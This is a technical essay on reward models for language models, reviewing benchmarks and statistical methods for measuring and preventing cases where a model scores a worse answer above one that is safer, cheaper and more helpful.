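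Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* that correcting for length alone is not enough to stop a policy from exploiting surface features.

### Answers that are more elaborate and also wrong

A test of dominance needs pairs in which the surface feature improves while the attributes get worse. The benchmark *RM-Bench* (2024) comes closest. According to *AdaJudge* (2026), *RM-Bench* has about 1,330 prompts on chat, code, mathematics and safety. Each prompt has a correct and an incorrect response, both written in three styles: short, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown formatting. Pairing every correct version with every incorrect one gives nine comparisons per prompt. The correct response is more elaborate in the "Easy" pairs, the styles match in the "Normal" pairs, and the incorrect response is more elaborate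 in the "Hard" pairs.

Wang and colleagues trained a reward model based on Gemma 2 9B, a language model from Google, on a public preference data set. The reward model scored the correct response higher in 87.6% of Easy pairs, 70.6% of Normal pairs and 42.4% of Hard pairs. The underlying answers are the same in all three groups, so the 45-point drop from Easy to Hard comes from differences in style.

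These three figures fit the additive picture surprisingly well. Converted to Bradley–Terry score gaps, they are 1.96, 0.88 and −0.31. The correct response's lead grows by 1.08 when it has the more elaborate style and shrinks by 1.18 when the incorrect response does. If style were purely additive, these two amounts would be equal. Correctness adds 0.88 when the styles match, so style counts for somewhat more. This is only a rough check, because the percentages average over very different kinds of prompt.

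Other recent models do little better on the Hard pairs. *BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on these pairs and on Arena-StyleConflict, a set it built from people's votes on chatbot answers, in which the answer favored by style lost the vote.

| Reward model | Correct on Hard pairs | Agreement with people on Arena-StyleConflict |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork V2 (Qwen3 1.7B) | 60.0% | 22.9% |
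| GRM (Llama 3.2 3B) | 48.9% | 36.2% |
| RM-Mistral 7B | 44.6% | 20.3% |
| InternLM2 7B | 58.3% | 50.7% |
| GRM (Llama 3.1 8B) | 50.9% | 34.1% |

These models average 52.5% on the Hard pairs, so their choices between a plain correct answer and an elaborate incorrect one are about as accurate as chance. The original benchmark paper had already reported in 2024 that even the best of nearly 40 reward models struggled to beat chance when style favoured the wrong answer.

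If we use correctness to measure helpfulness and tokens to measure cost, one response dominates the other in many Hard pairs, and the error rates of 40–58% are the closest thing to a measured rate of dominance violations. They probably overstate that rate for chat, where a short correct answer may leave out details that people want. Some safety prompts call for a refusal, which is safer but less responsive than the alternative, so those pairs may be trade-offs. Mathematics and code are the clearest cases of dominance, since a longer solution with the wrong result has few advantages over a shorter correct one.

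The lower figures for Arena-StyleConflict are weaker evidence because they measure disagreement with a human choice, and nobody recorded which response was safer, cheaper or more helpful. The selection of pairs also lowers the models' scores. A reward model that gave style the same weight as the average voter does would still do badly on pairs selected because the voter chose the response with the less favored style.

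*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) describes a reward model that scored a long, incorrect answer with several steps of mathematical reasoning above a concise, correct one. The incorrect answer was in the 99.8th percentile of all the responses the model scored. If both answer the same question, this ranking violates dominance, because the correct answer is more helpful and uses fewer tokens.

In *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026), a reward model trained with a different method got a simpler case right. Given a question about the capital of Italy, it scored "Rome" above both "It is Rome" and "Rome, also known as The Eternal City". The longer answers are equally correct but use more tokens, so the ranking respects dominance. The examples in both papers were chosen to illustrate a method, and neither paper reports how often dominance holds.

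### Patterns specific to a data set

Reward models also learn regularities that belong to the way a data set was built. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, looked for them in two collections of human preferences, PRISM with 57,900 pairs and COMMUNITY with 137,000. They trained the same small reward model on 25 random subsets of each collection, arranged so that each pair was in the training data 20 times and held out five times. Their measure of memorisation is

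(average predicted chance of the human's choice when the pair is in training) − (the same average when it is held out).

They then labelled each response with 84 features, added the data sets' records about users and responses, and fitted a second model to find which differences between responses predicted memorisation.

In PRISM, where the responses come from 21 language models, the strongest predictor was which model wrote each response. The reward models favoured the styles of certain language models, mostly the ones people liked. When a person chose the response from a less favoured model, the reward models predicted the choice much worse if they had not seen that pair in training. In COMMUNITY, where one language model wrote all the responses to a given prompt, memorisation was high for users with at most a secondary education, nearly all of whom had joined in a second wave of recruitment.

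The style of a favoured language model can, like the length term, raise a worse answer's score above a better one's, because style varies between responses. A recruitment wave is a property of the user, so it is the same for both responses. If a reward model detects the wave from the prompt and adds a fixed amount to both scores, their order doesn't change. The wave can cause a reversal only by changing how much other features count.

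Verhoeven and colleagues found a similar pattern for length and for compliance with the user's request. On pairs outside the training data, the reward models did well when people had chosen the longer or more complex response, or the one that complied. They had to memorise the exceptions, including refusals. A reward model that relies on compliance for unfamiliar prompts may score a harmful answer above a refusal, though choosing between those two usually involves a trade-off between safety and helpfulness. Features related to flattery explained little.

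Verhoeven and colleagues report associations in existing data. They did not change a surface feature while holding safety, cost and helpfulness fixed or making them worse, so their results identify likely sources of dominance violations but don't show that any occurred.

### Surface features that track quality

A defender of these reward models can reply that longer or better organised answers often are better. The evidence supports this for list formatting. In tests by Bharadwaj and colleagues, the reward models disagreed with people about formatting in only about 15% of pairs, because people also preferred the lists. Ease of reading may be an attribute that safety, cost and helpfulness leave out, which is the omitted-attribute defence.

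The reply does not justify a reversal, though, if the feature is only a sign of quality. Length may be useful evidence of helpfulness to someone who cannot judge helpfulness directly, but it stops being evidence once we know that the longer answer is less helpful. The reply can explain why the model learned to use length, but the model still ranks that pair incorrectly.

A study can test whether people value a feature itself or the quality it usually accompanies by changing only that feature and asking people to choose between the responses. In a sample of the data used to train the reward models, when only one response had the feature, people chose the one with jargon 54.4% of the time and the one formatted as a list 65.5% of the time. When Bharadwaj and colleagues varied each feature separately, the link with people's choices became weaker for jargon and stronger for formatting. This suggests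 that people chose responses with jargon partly for other qualities of those responses, but that they like lists for their own sake.

Human voters can share a mistake, such as trusting an answer because it looks organised. A stronger study would also measure the feature's intended benefit, such as whether people who follow formatted instructions finish sooner or make fewer errors.

A reward model can give too much weight even to a feature that people value, such as formatting. A study could pair a formatted answer with a plain one, make the formatted answer worse in steps by removing a safety warning or adding an unnecessary expense, and record when people switch to the plain one. If the reward model switches at about the same point, its weight on formatting matches theirs. If it still scores the formatted answer higher well past that point, the excess weight is a surface effect, even though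 people do like formatting.

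## How to test a reward model for dominance violations

No published test appears to measure how often a reward model scores a response above one that is safer, cheaper and more helpful. The closest figures come from studies with other aims. The error rates on the Hard pairs of *RM-Bench* use correctness and length as stand-ins for helpfulness and cost. *SEAL* relies on coarse labels for helpfulness and harmlessness. The 2.24% that Nasipuri and colleagues report concerns agreement among people.

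A developer can measure the violation rate directly by collecting pairs in which one response happens to dominate, by rewriting good responses to make them worse, or by writing options with explicit safety ratings, prices and helpfulness ratings. Each method has different weaknesses, so a reward model that does well on one may still violate dominance often in use.

### Data with the necessary ratings

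Testing for dominance violations requires separate ratings of safety, cost and helpfulness for both responses, along with the reward model's score for each. These are enough to identify a violation, but people's overall preference between the two responses helps explain it. If people also chose the dominated response, the reward model may have learned the reversal from human choices. If they chose the dominating response, the fitting procedure or a surface feature is a more likely cause.

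None of the widely used preference data sets seems to contain both an overall preference and ratings of safety, cost and helpfulness. PKU-SafeRLHF, from Peking University, comes closest on safety and helpfulness, because its annotators judged the two separately. Its harm labels run from 0 to 3 for each response (Huo, Wang and colleagues, 2025, *Probing Preference Representations*). HelpSteer has ratings for helpfulness but not for safety. *RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) compares other sets and lists no evaluation of harmlessness for UltraFeedback and only a yes-or-no judgement for Anthropic's HH-RLHF and the benchmark RewardBench. None of these sets has ratings of what it would cost to follow the advice.

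Developers can already use PKU-SafeRLHF to test two attributes, helpfulness and safety. They would take pairs that the reward model was not trained on, keep those in which the more helpful response also has the lower harm label, and count how often the model scores the other response higher. Requiring the harm labels to differ by at least two levels would remove many doubtful cases. Adding cost to the test would require new ratings and probably new prompts, because many of the existing prompts ask for something harmful, and the cost of acting on such an answer hardly matters. Questions about repairs, travel or software would be more suitable.

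The instructions to raters also matter, because a rater who dislikes an answer may mark it down on every criterion, which makes a trade-off look like dominance. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), which extends Safe RLHF to models that also process images, guards against this by telling raters to ignore ethics and safety when judging helpfulness. A detailed answer can therefore score well even if it raises ethical concerns, and a bare refusal scores 0.

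### Finding pairs in which one response dominates

The most realistic test uses responses as language models write them:

1. Collect prompts of the kind that users send, and generate several responses to each with different language models.
2. Have separate groups of people rate safety, cost and helpfulness, without seeing the reward model's scores or one another's ratings. Give the people who rate cost current prices, and record tokens separately from what the user would spend.
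3. Keep the pairs in which one response leads on all three attributes by a chosen minimum.
4. Score both responses with the reward model and calculate the share of pairs in which the dominated one scores higher.

Suppose the reward model commits 15 violations in 500 pairs, a rate of 3%. With n pairs and an observed rate p, the 95% Wilson interval for the underlying rate is

[p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n), where z = 1.96.

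Here, the interval is (0.0338 ± 0.0154) / 1.0077, or about 1.8% to 4.9%. The Wilson interval suits this test because violations may be rare. With no violations in 500 pairs, the usual formula, p ± 1.96 √(p(1 − p)/n), gives an interval of zero width, even though the test can't rule out violations. The Wilson interval runs from 0 to 0.8%.

Both formulas assume independent pairs. If each prompt supplies five pairs, a prompt whose responses the reward model scores poorly can produce several violations at once. With a correlation of 0.3 between pairs from the same prompt, 500 pairs carry about as much information as 227 independent ones, and the interval widens to 1.4–6.1%. Using one pair per prompt avoids this correlation.

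Natural pairs show how the reward model scores the kind of text it will be given in training, but they don't explain its errors. When the model scores the dominated response higher, that response may also be longer, more confident or better formatted, and any of these could be the cause.

### Rating errors that look like violations

The interval covers only the luck of which pairs entered the sample. If raters wrongly judge that one response is better on every attribute, the pair may really be a trade-off, and the reward model may be right to prefer the other response. Let f be the share of test pairs that raters mislabelled in this way, u the reward model's rate of apparent violations on those pairs, and v its true violation rate on the rest. Then

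observed rate = (1 − f)v + fu.

In most mislabelled pairs, the response labelled better will still be better on two attributes and slightly worse on the third, so a sensible reward model will usually score it higher. Suppose u is therefore 25%. If raters mislabelled 10% of the pairs, those pairs would add 2.5 percentage points to the observed rate. An observed rate of 3% would then correspond to a true rate of (0.03 − 0.025) / 0.9, or about 0.6%.

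Collecting repeated ratings and requiring a minimum gap both reduce f, the share of apparently dominated pairs in which the leading response is not truly better on all three attributes. The table shows f under a simple model. The true difference between two responses on each attribute varies normally with a standard deviation of one point, and one rater's estimate of that difference has an error of the same size. Attributes and errors are independent.

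| Minimum gap in average rating | 1 rating | 3 ratings | 5 ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 42% | 35% |
| 1 point on every attribute | 32% | 6% | 1% |
| 2 points on every attribute | 11% | 0.1% | under 0.01% |

Averaging five ratings without requiring a minimum gap still mislabels a third of the pairs, because many differences are close to zero. Averaging and requiring a gap together work far better, but few pairs qualify. In this model, one response is better on every attribute in a quarter of all pairs, but only 1.2% of all pairs have a response whose average over five ratings is at least a point higher on every attribute. Finding 500 such pairs would mean rating about 42,000. Real attributes may rise and fall together, which would make dominance more common. A developer can also screen the responses with a language model and send only promising pairs to human raters.

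Discarding close pairs is right for a test because a test needs fewer pairs than training does, and a mislabelled pair harms it more. In training, discarding them can be wasteful. *GPDPO* reports that using strict dominance to choose training pairs for a policy lowered accuracy by 1.51 percentage points, and attributes the drop to the loss of usable pairs.

A language model's ratings can't simply replace people's. Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4 score responses, then asked three people to compare 200 pairs. GPT-4 agreed with people on 75.4% of the helpfulness pairs and 78.0% of the harmlessness pairs. If people were right in every disagreement and GPT-4's errors on the two attributes were independent, GPT-4 would get both right in only 59% of pairs and at least one wrong in the other 41%. This estimate is pessimistic because people also make mistakes, and Zhou and colleagues made the benchmark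 harder by leaving out pairs with large score gaps. But if f were close to 41%, a violation rate of a few percent would be impossible to detect.

More ratings also don't help when raters make the same mistake. If both the raters and the reward model score confident prose too highly, the reward model's preference for the worse response looks correct, and the test misses a real violation. Rating errors can therefore make the observed violation rate too low as well as too high.

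An expert audit can catch both kinds of error. Suppose experts recheck all 15 apparent violations and a random 100 of the other 485 pairs, without knowing which are which, and find that 12 of the 15 and 8 of the 100 are trade-offs. That leaves 3 true violations and about 446 correctly ordered dominated pairs. The violation rate is then 0.7%, with an interval of roughly 0.2–1.9% that doesn't include the uncertainty from the sample of 100. If the experts also find pairs among the 100 in which raters had the dominance backwards, the correction must add those as missed violations.

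### Rewriting a response to make it worse

A tester can avoid searching for rare pairs by making them. The drain answer that recommends a plunger might tell the user to wear gloves, suggest a $10 plunger, and explain how to seal the other basin of a double sink so that the plunger has suction. A worse version could drop the gloves, suggest a $40 plunger that works no better, and leave out the second basin, with neutral wording added to keep the length the same. The procedure is:

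1. Start with a good response and worsen one attribute at a time, giving a chain of four versions from the original to one that is worse on all three.
2. Keep the length within a few percent, and the tone and formatting unchanged.
3. Have independent raters confirm that each change worsened the intended attribute and left the others alone.
4. Score all four versions. The score of the last should be lower than that of the original, and no step should raise it.

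The test gives a violation rate for the complete change and one for each step. The step rates show which steps cause failures. For example, a reward model may raise its score for the more expensive plunger but lower it by more for the missing glove advice. Comparing only the first and last versions would miss the first error, even though it violates dominance, since each step makes one attribute worse and leaves the other two tied.

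Step 2 is difficult because language models change more than they are asked to. To address this, *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to change one attribute of a response and then change it back, and compares the reward model's scores for the two rewrites. If the language model always corrects typos, both rewrites have correct spelling, so the corrections don't affect the difference in scores.

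In their clearest experiment, Reber and colleagues tested whether starting a film review with a vowel changes its score, which it should not. They added typos only to reviews that started with a vowel. One such review scored −7.6. When GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant, it also fixed the typos, and the score rose to −5.6. Rewriting it again to start with a vowel left the score at −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite suggests that the vowel lowers the score by two points, while comparing the two rewrites gives the correct answer of zero. Across the data set, the estimate from two rewrites stayed near zero as they added more typos, but the estimate from one rewrite moved away from it. Rewriting 25,000 reviews twice cost about $60.

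With real reward models, the method estimated much smaller effects of length, complexity and helpfulness than a simple comparison of responses with and without each attribute. Some of what looks like length bias may therefore come from other differences between long and short responses. One of the reward models was built to reduce several biases in an earlier one, including length bias. The method's estimates suggested that it had improved less on length than the simple comparison implied, and that it might have started to penalise complexity.

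A tester would rewrite the original response to be worse on all three attributes, restore them in a second rewrite, and check that the restored version outscores the worsened one. Reber and colleagues prove their guarantee only for the average effect over many responses, so the tester also has to report any individual pairs in which the worsened version scores higher. Their proof also assumes that accidental changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite, and that they affect the score separately from the target attribute. The first assumption may fail here because removing a safety warning tends to shorten a response and restoring one tends to lengthen it, so the tester still has to check the length of every version.

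Crome, the training method in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, could supply similar pairs. A language model picks out attributes that matter for a question, such as factual accuracy, and writes versions of an answer that are better or worse on one of them. Crome trains the reward model to prefer the better version. It also pairs answers with an unrelated question, for which neither is useful, and trains the model to treat them as tied. Crome raised average accuracy on RewardBench by up to 5.4 percentage points and accuracy on safety by 13.2, but these scores don't measure how often the model still prefers a deliberately worsened answer. Crome keeps mainly the pairs that an earlier reward model was uncertain about or got wrong, which makes training more efficient but would inflate a violation rate measured on those pairs.

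People can make some of the changes by hand. *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024) changed one important fact in each response, for example from saying that a condition always holds to saying that it never does. Language models acting as judges lowered their scores less for these errors than for a sarcastic tone. These judges were not scalar reward models, but errors like these would suit a dominance test well because nobody has to trust a rewriter to make the answer worse.

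A dominance test should include a control that measures how much scores move when nothing important changes. *DynaCF* (2026) rewrites only the formatting, wordiness or tone of the preferred response and counts a flip if it then scores below the unchanged rejected response. If such rewrites often cause flips, small differences in wording could explain many apparent dominance violations.

Holding style fixed also removes the surface features that probably cause many reversals in practice. A second version of the test should therefore make the worsened response longer or better formatted and measure how much of either change it takes to reverse the scores.

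### Options with stated safety, price and helpfulness

Both tests so far rely on someone's uncertain judgment of how safe, costly and helpful a response is. A tester can remove that uncertainty by stating the values in the prompt. For example, a prompt might say that service A has a safety rating of 9 out of 10, a helpfulness rating of 8 and a price of $40, while service B has a safety rating of 6, a helpfulness rating of 5 and a price of $90, and ask which to book. The two responses, "Book service A" and "Book service B", have the same length and style. If the reward model scores "Book service A" lower, it violates dominance on the stated attributes.

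*Token Noise and the Illusion of Preference* (2024) contains a template for such questions, which it uses to study language models as choosers. Each hotel costs $120 or $210 and is 2 or 8 miles away. The 16 combinations include 10 in which one hotel dominates, 2 trade-offs and 4 ties, but the better hotel is both cheaper and closer in only 2. Adding a third attribute with two levels gives 64 combinations, again with only 2 cases of strict dominance. With three levels for each attribute there are 729 combinations:

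| Type of comparison | Number |
|---|---|
| Strict dominance on all three attributes | 54 |
| Dominance with at least one tie | 324 |
| Trade-off | 324 |
| Tie on everything | 27 |

The tester then proceeds as follows:

1. Write the questions for several subjects, such as repairs, hotels and software, and state in each that the options are otherwise identical.
2. Swap the options and their labels, so that the better one is A in half the questions and B in the other half.
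3. Score both answers and calculate the violation rate separately for strict dominance and for dominance with ties.
4. Repeat with the numbers written differently, for example as words or as star ratings.

Swapping the labels matters even though the reward model scores each answer separately. Suppose it adds 0.4 to any answer that recommends option A, and the better option's attributes raise its score by 0.3 relative to the other option. The better option leads by 0.7 when it is A and trails by 0.1 when it is B. The average lead of 0.3 shows that the reward model uses the attributes correctly, but it still violates dominance in half the questions. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) found that all but one of the open-weight models it tested preferred the first option when the portfolios were nearly identical. The same models all respected stochastic dominance when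 choosing between portfolios. This suggests that language models can compare stated options, but training on human preferences could change how a reward model built from one of them uses the numbers.

A high price can also be a sign of quality. In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026), some language models in some conditions became more likely to choose a hotel room as its price rose, apparently because they treated price as a sign of comfort. A reward model that does the same violates dominance on the listed attributes, but it might be responding to an unlisted one. The question should therefore specify that the options are otherwise identical. If the reversal persists, an unlisted attribute is unlikely to explain it.

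The main weakness of this design is that real answers rarely come with ratings. A reward model that correctly compares 9 with 6 may still fail to detect that a paragraph omits a safety warning. Passing the test is therefore weak evidence about ordinary responses, though a failure is strong evidence of a problem because the model was given all the information it needed.

### What existing tests of reward models measure

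Huo and colleagues built MRMBench to check whether a reward model's internal representation contains information about six dimensions: harmlessness, helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They freeze the reward model and train a linear classifier, called a probe, on the vector from which the model computes its score. Each probe trains on about 10,000–15,000 labelled responses and then labels about 1,000 new ones. The easy version has two labels, such as harmful and harmless, and the hard version has three.

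| Model | Easy, average | Hard, average | Harmlessness, easy | Helpfulness, easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPM (Llama 3.1 8B) | 79.6% | 67.0% | 90.9% | 71.1% |
| Eurus-RM 7B | 78.4% | 66.1% | 82.2% | 70.0% |
| RM-Mistral 7B | 76.2% | 50.2% | 67.3% | 70.9% |
| RM-Gemma 2B | 74.4% | 44.4% | 54.5% | 71.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct (baseline) | 75.2% | 62.0% | 80.4% | 66.3% |

No reward model ranked near the top on every dimension. In another experiment, with ten reward models, accuracy on the hard version correlated at more than 0.8 with the quality of the policies trained with those models. Some accuracies may be weak evidence about the representation, though. Five models score exactly 90.9% on complexity in the easy version, and two score exactly 54.5% on harmlessness. This would happen if the probe gave nearly every response the more common label.

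A reward model can encode safety without rewarding it, so even a perfect probe would not show that the model respects dominance. Suppose a representation consists of one number for safety and one for helpfulness, and the reward is helpfulness minus half of safety. A probe can recover safety perfectly, but the reward model violates dominance whenever one response leads on both attributes and its lead on safety is more than twice its lead on helpfulness. Poor probe results are more informative in one respect, since a model with no usable information about an attribute cannot reward it reliably. MRMBench has no probe for cost. It also takes its harm and helpfulness labels from different data sets, so its labels cannot identify pairs in which one response is better on both.

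Other tests check whether a reward model ignores changes that should not matter. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) applied 28 transformations to RewardBench, such as paraphrasing, adding typos and renaming variables in code, and rescored the pairs with ten leading reward models. The transformations preserve the meaning, or at least which of the two responses is better. On mathematics problems, swapping the formats of the right and wrong answers lowered one model's accuracy from over 95% to 73%. Some other transformations pushed accuracy below chance.

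Wu and colleagues also trained reward models of their own, one in the standard way and one with a penalty for scoring paraphrases differently.

| Type of prompt | Standard, before and after transformation | With penalty, before and after transformation |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6%, 78.3% | 90.5%, 82.6% |
| Hard chat | 70.6%, 54.1% | 66.4%, 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6%, 75.3% | 78.9%, 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6%, 65.9% | 84.9%, 69.1% |

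The penalty made the model more stable, including under transformations it had not seen in training. But a stable model can still violate dominance. A reward model that gave every response the same score would be perfectly stable, and one that always preferred the more dangerous answer could be too. Stability tests are most useful alongside a dominance test, to show whether its result depends on the wording.

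Standard benchmarks measure accuracy on pairs with a single correct answer. RMB, by Zhou and colleagues, has more than 18,000 pairs covering 37 kinds of request for helpfulness and 12 for harmlessness. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B chose correctly in 78.1% of the helpfulness pairs and 75.9% of the harmlessness pairs. The two sets use different prompts, so a response that wins on helpfulness has no harmlessness score, and we can't tell whether the pair is dominated or a trade-off. The more recent *RMGAP* (2026) evaluates 24 model configurations with 7 billion to 685 billion parameters. It measures accuracy on pairs, success at picking the best of several responses, and whether rankings stay the same when the prompt is paraphrased. None of these measures separates dominated pairs from trade-offs.

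RMB's best-of-N test would be easy to adapt. The reward model passes an item only if it scores the best response above every other response in a list. If each list contained one response and several others that it dominates, the failure rate would measure how often selection by reward returns an answer that is worse on every attribute than another answer in the list.

### Searching for failures

If violations are rare, a random sample may contain too few to study. Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*, look for pairs on which two reward models disagree most. They generated five responses to each of 1,000 prompts, scored them with ten reward models, and rescaled each model's scores to run from 0 to 1. For reward models A and B, with rescaled scores s_A and s_B, they selected the ten pairs of responses with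 the largest values of

|[s_A(y₁) − s_A(y₂)] − [s_B(y₁) − s_B(y₂)]|.

Claude Sonnet 4 judged which response was better in 450 pairs of responses, ten for each of the 45 combinations of reward models. It agreed with Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B on 91.6% of the pairs selected for that model, but with Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B on only 24.9%.

When two reward models prefer different responses, the judge has to side with one of them, so the average across all models will be close to 50% however good or bad they are. The ten published figures average 49.9%. The 24.9% therefore does not mean that the model is usually wrong. The figures rank the models on unusual pairs, and the ranking depends on the test, since the model that came first here was among the weaker ones on RMB.

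The method would still help to find dominance violations with fewer ratings. If one response dominates the other and two reward models disagree about the pair, at least one model has violated dominance or scored the two responses equally. Raters could therefore concentrate on pairs with large disagreements. But the method misses any violation that both models share, such as one caused by a common preference for longer responses. To estimate how often violations occur, the tester also has to rate a random sample of the remaining pairs and weight each group's violation rate by its share of the pool.

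A search can also write new responses. Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, build a response one token at a time with a language model trained to give preferred answers. At each step they consider its most likely next tokens and choose the one with the lowest value of

r(x, response so far) − α log π(token),

where π is the language model's probability for the token and α controls how much fluency counts. The result should be an acceptable answer with an unusually low reward. They count a failure if it scores below the rejected response in the original pair. They also run the search in reverse, looking for bad answers with high rewards. With Qwen models, the search found failures that involved switching languages, which nobody had told it to look for.

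They then trained new reward models on the failures and report that robustness improved by 35–45% on average. They define a failure by whether an answer is of the preferred or the rejected kind. To establish a dominance violation, raters would have to confirm that the lower-scoring answer is safer, cheaper and more helpful than the higher-scoring one. A longer search will also usually find more failures, so the number found is a poor measure of how often violations occur in ordinary use.

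*RewardExplainer* (2026) looks for general patterns instead of individual failures. It adds or removes a behaviour in a response, rescores the response, and describes what the reward model rewards. An evaluator given only this description and two responses then predicts which response will score higher. A tester could use a description such as "rewards recommending professional products" as a hypothesis and check it with cheap and expensive versions of the same advice.

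### Reporting the results

A single violation rate hides whether the reward model fails only on close pairs. The 15 violations in 500 might be distributed like this:

| Smallest gap on any attribute | Pairs | Violations | Rate | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 points | 200 | 12 | 6.0% | 3.5–10.2% |
| 2 to 3 points | 200 | 3 | 1.5% | 0.5–4.3% |
| More than 3 points | 100 | 0 | 0% | 0–3.7% |

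A violation rate that falls as the gaps grow, as this one does, suggests rating errors, or small surface effects that outweigh small advantages. A rate that stays high is more worrying, because the reward model may be penalising the attributes themselves, as in the four-option example. The report should also give the reward difference for each violation, since the violation's effect on a trained policy depends on it.

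The rate also depends on the mix of prompts. Answers to mathematics questions differ clearly in correctness but provide little information about safety, and advice on repairs may be the only category in which prices vary. Reporting a separate rate for each type of prompt shows whether a low average comes from easy prompts. Each rate needs enough pairs to be informative. Three violations in 100 pairs is also a rate of 3%, but the interval runs from 1.0% to 8.5%.

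When a developer tests two reward models on the same pairs, the pairs where only one model fails can be evidence of a difference even if the models' separate intervals overlap. Suppose one model commits 15 violations in 500 pairs and the other 25, with 10 in common. Their intervals are 1.8–4.9% and 3.4–7.3%, which overlap. But on the 20 pairs where only one model fails, the second accounts for 15 failures and the first for 5. If the two were equally reliable, a split at least that uneven would occur about 4% of the time.

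## Reward models designed to respect dominance

When a single network scores the gel above the plunger, the developer cannot tell which attribute it got wrong. A multi-attribute reward model scores safety, cost and helpfulness separately, then combines the three scores into a total. The developer can choose a monotone combination, under which raising an attribute's score never lowers the total.

### The guarantee and its limit

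Write s_i(y) for the model's score of response y on attribute i, and let the total R(y) be the sum of w_i × s_i(y), with every weight w_i positive. If A scores at least as high as C on every attribute and higher on one, then

R(A) − R(C) = sum over i of w_i × (s_i(A) − s_i(C)) > 0,

because no term is negative and at least one is positive.

The proof uses no data and assumes nothing about voters, so it also covers responses that nobody has compared, which the linear-program constraints do not. A small neural network that takes the attribute scores as inputs can replace the weighted sum. It is also monotone if its weights are non-negative and its activation functions never decrease.

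Separate scores are not enough without the restriction on the weights. In the four-option example, the fitted weights on helpfulness and safety were both negative, even though the scores were perfectly accurate. If we rule out negative weights, the best fit uses helpfulness alone. This removes every reversal and barely raises the loss, but it ignores safety.

The guarantee also applies only to the scores being combined, which may be wrong. Suppose the gel answer has a reassuring tone, and the model gives it 10 for safety when it deserves 5. All the other scores are correct.

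| Weights on safety, cost, helpfulness | Plunger | Gel, correct scores | Gel, safety misjudged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 8.0 | 5.3 | 7.0 |
| 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 8.7 | 5.1 | 9.1 |

With most of the weight on safety, the gel ranks above the plunger, although the plunger is better on every true attribute. This happens because the individual scores wrongly show a trade-off between the two. A developer who weights safety heavily therefore needs an especially accurate safety score.

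Errors in the attribute scores partly cancel in the total if they are independent. Suppose A leads B by one point on each of three equally weighted attributes, and the model's estimate of each lead has a normal error with a standard deviation of one point. The model then ranks B above A on any single attribute in 16% of such pairs, but on the total in only 4%. If a common cause, such as a confident tone, gives the three errors a correlation of 0.8, the figure for the total rises to 14%. Attribute scores usually come from separate output layers, called heads, on one shared network, so correlated errors are likely. The tests for dominance violations apply to the separate scores as much as to the total.

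### Positive weights from the spread of ratings

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ENCORE*, combine scores for ten safety rules, such as respect for privacy and the avoidance of discrimination. The weight on rule k is

w_k = exp(−H_k / τ) / (sum over all rules j of exp(−H_j / τ)),

where H_k is the entropy of the rule's ratings in the training data. Entropy is zero if every response gets the same rating and highest if the ratings are spread evenly over the scale. The parameter τ, set to 2 by default, controls how strongly entropy counts. An exponential is always positive, so the total is monotone in the ten scores by construction.

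The formula comes from an observed correlation. Llama 3 70B rated both responses in about 70,000 pairs from two public safety data sets, and Li and colleagues checked how often each rule favoured the response that people had chosen. Rules with higher entropy were less accurate, with a correlation of −0.93 across the ten rules overall, and −0.84 and −0.96 in the two data sets separately. Li and colleagues then trained a model based on Llama 3.1 8B on the ratings and tested it on the safety tasks of RewardBench. They report that it beat equal weights, random weights, a single-score Bradley–Terry model, language models acting as judges, and several larger reward models.

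The argument for weighting rules by entropy is weaker than the correlation suggests. A rule that rated every chosen response 1 and every rejected response 0 would have perfect accuracy, but also the highest entropy possible with two ratings. The theorem that Li and colleagues offer in support concerns a rule that doesn't rate better responses higher, which is a different property from having high entropy. Entropy also has only a mild effect on the weights. With five rating levels, it cannot exceed 1.61, so at τ = 2 no rule can get more than 2.2 times the weight of another.

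Dominance doesn't depend on these entropy-based weights, since equal weights would also respect it. The guarantee covers ten aspects of safety but not cost or helpfulness. Entropy would also be a poor way to weigh safety, cost and helpfulness against one another. Adding prompts with a wider range of prices would spread out the cost ratings and so lower the weight on cost, even if people cared about money as much as before.

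### Transforming scores before adding them

In a plain sum, two high scores can make up for a very low third. With equal weights, a response that scores 1 on safety and 9 on both cost and helpfulness beats one that scores 6 on all three, by 19 to 18. If the developer adds the square roots of the scores instead, the second response wins by 7.35 to 7. The square root is a concave function, meaning it rises more slowly as the score increases, so an extra point counts for more when the score is low.

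This combination is monotone by construction because the square root never falls as the score rises. The plunger still scores higher than the gel, 8.45 to 6.88. Any increasing transformation preserves dominance and changes only the trade-offs. A cap on scores above 8 gives a slightly weaker guarantee, since a dominating response may only tie. A transformation that rewards closeness to a target, such as an ideal length, is not monotone, because the total falls once the score passes the target.

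Concave transformations also magnify errors in low scores. A small error in a safety score near 1 changes the total three times as much as the same error near 9. Low scores matter most for avoiding harm, so they need to be the most accurate.

### Weights that depend on the prompt

Safety should get more weight for a question about mixing cleaning products than for a request for a film recommendation. A developer can make each weight a function w_i(x) of the prompt x and keep the guarantee, because both responses in a comparison answer the same prompt and so get the same weights. The two-line proof then applies to each prompt separately. The proof requires that the weights are never negative and depend only on the prompt. If they also depend on the response, A and C can be scored with different weights, and the proof fails.

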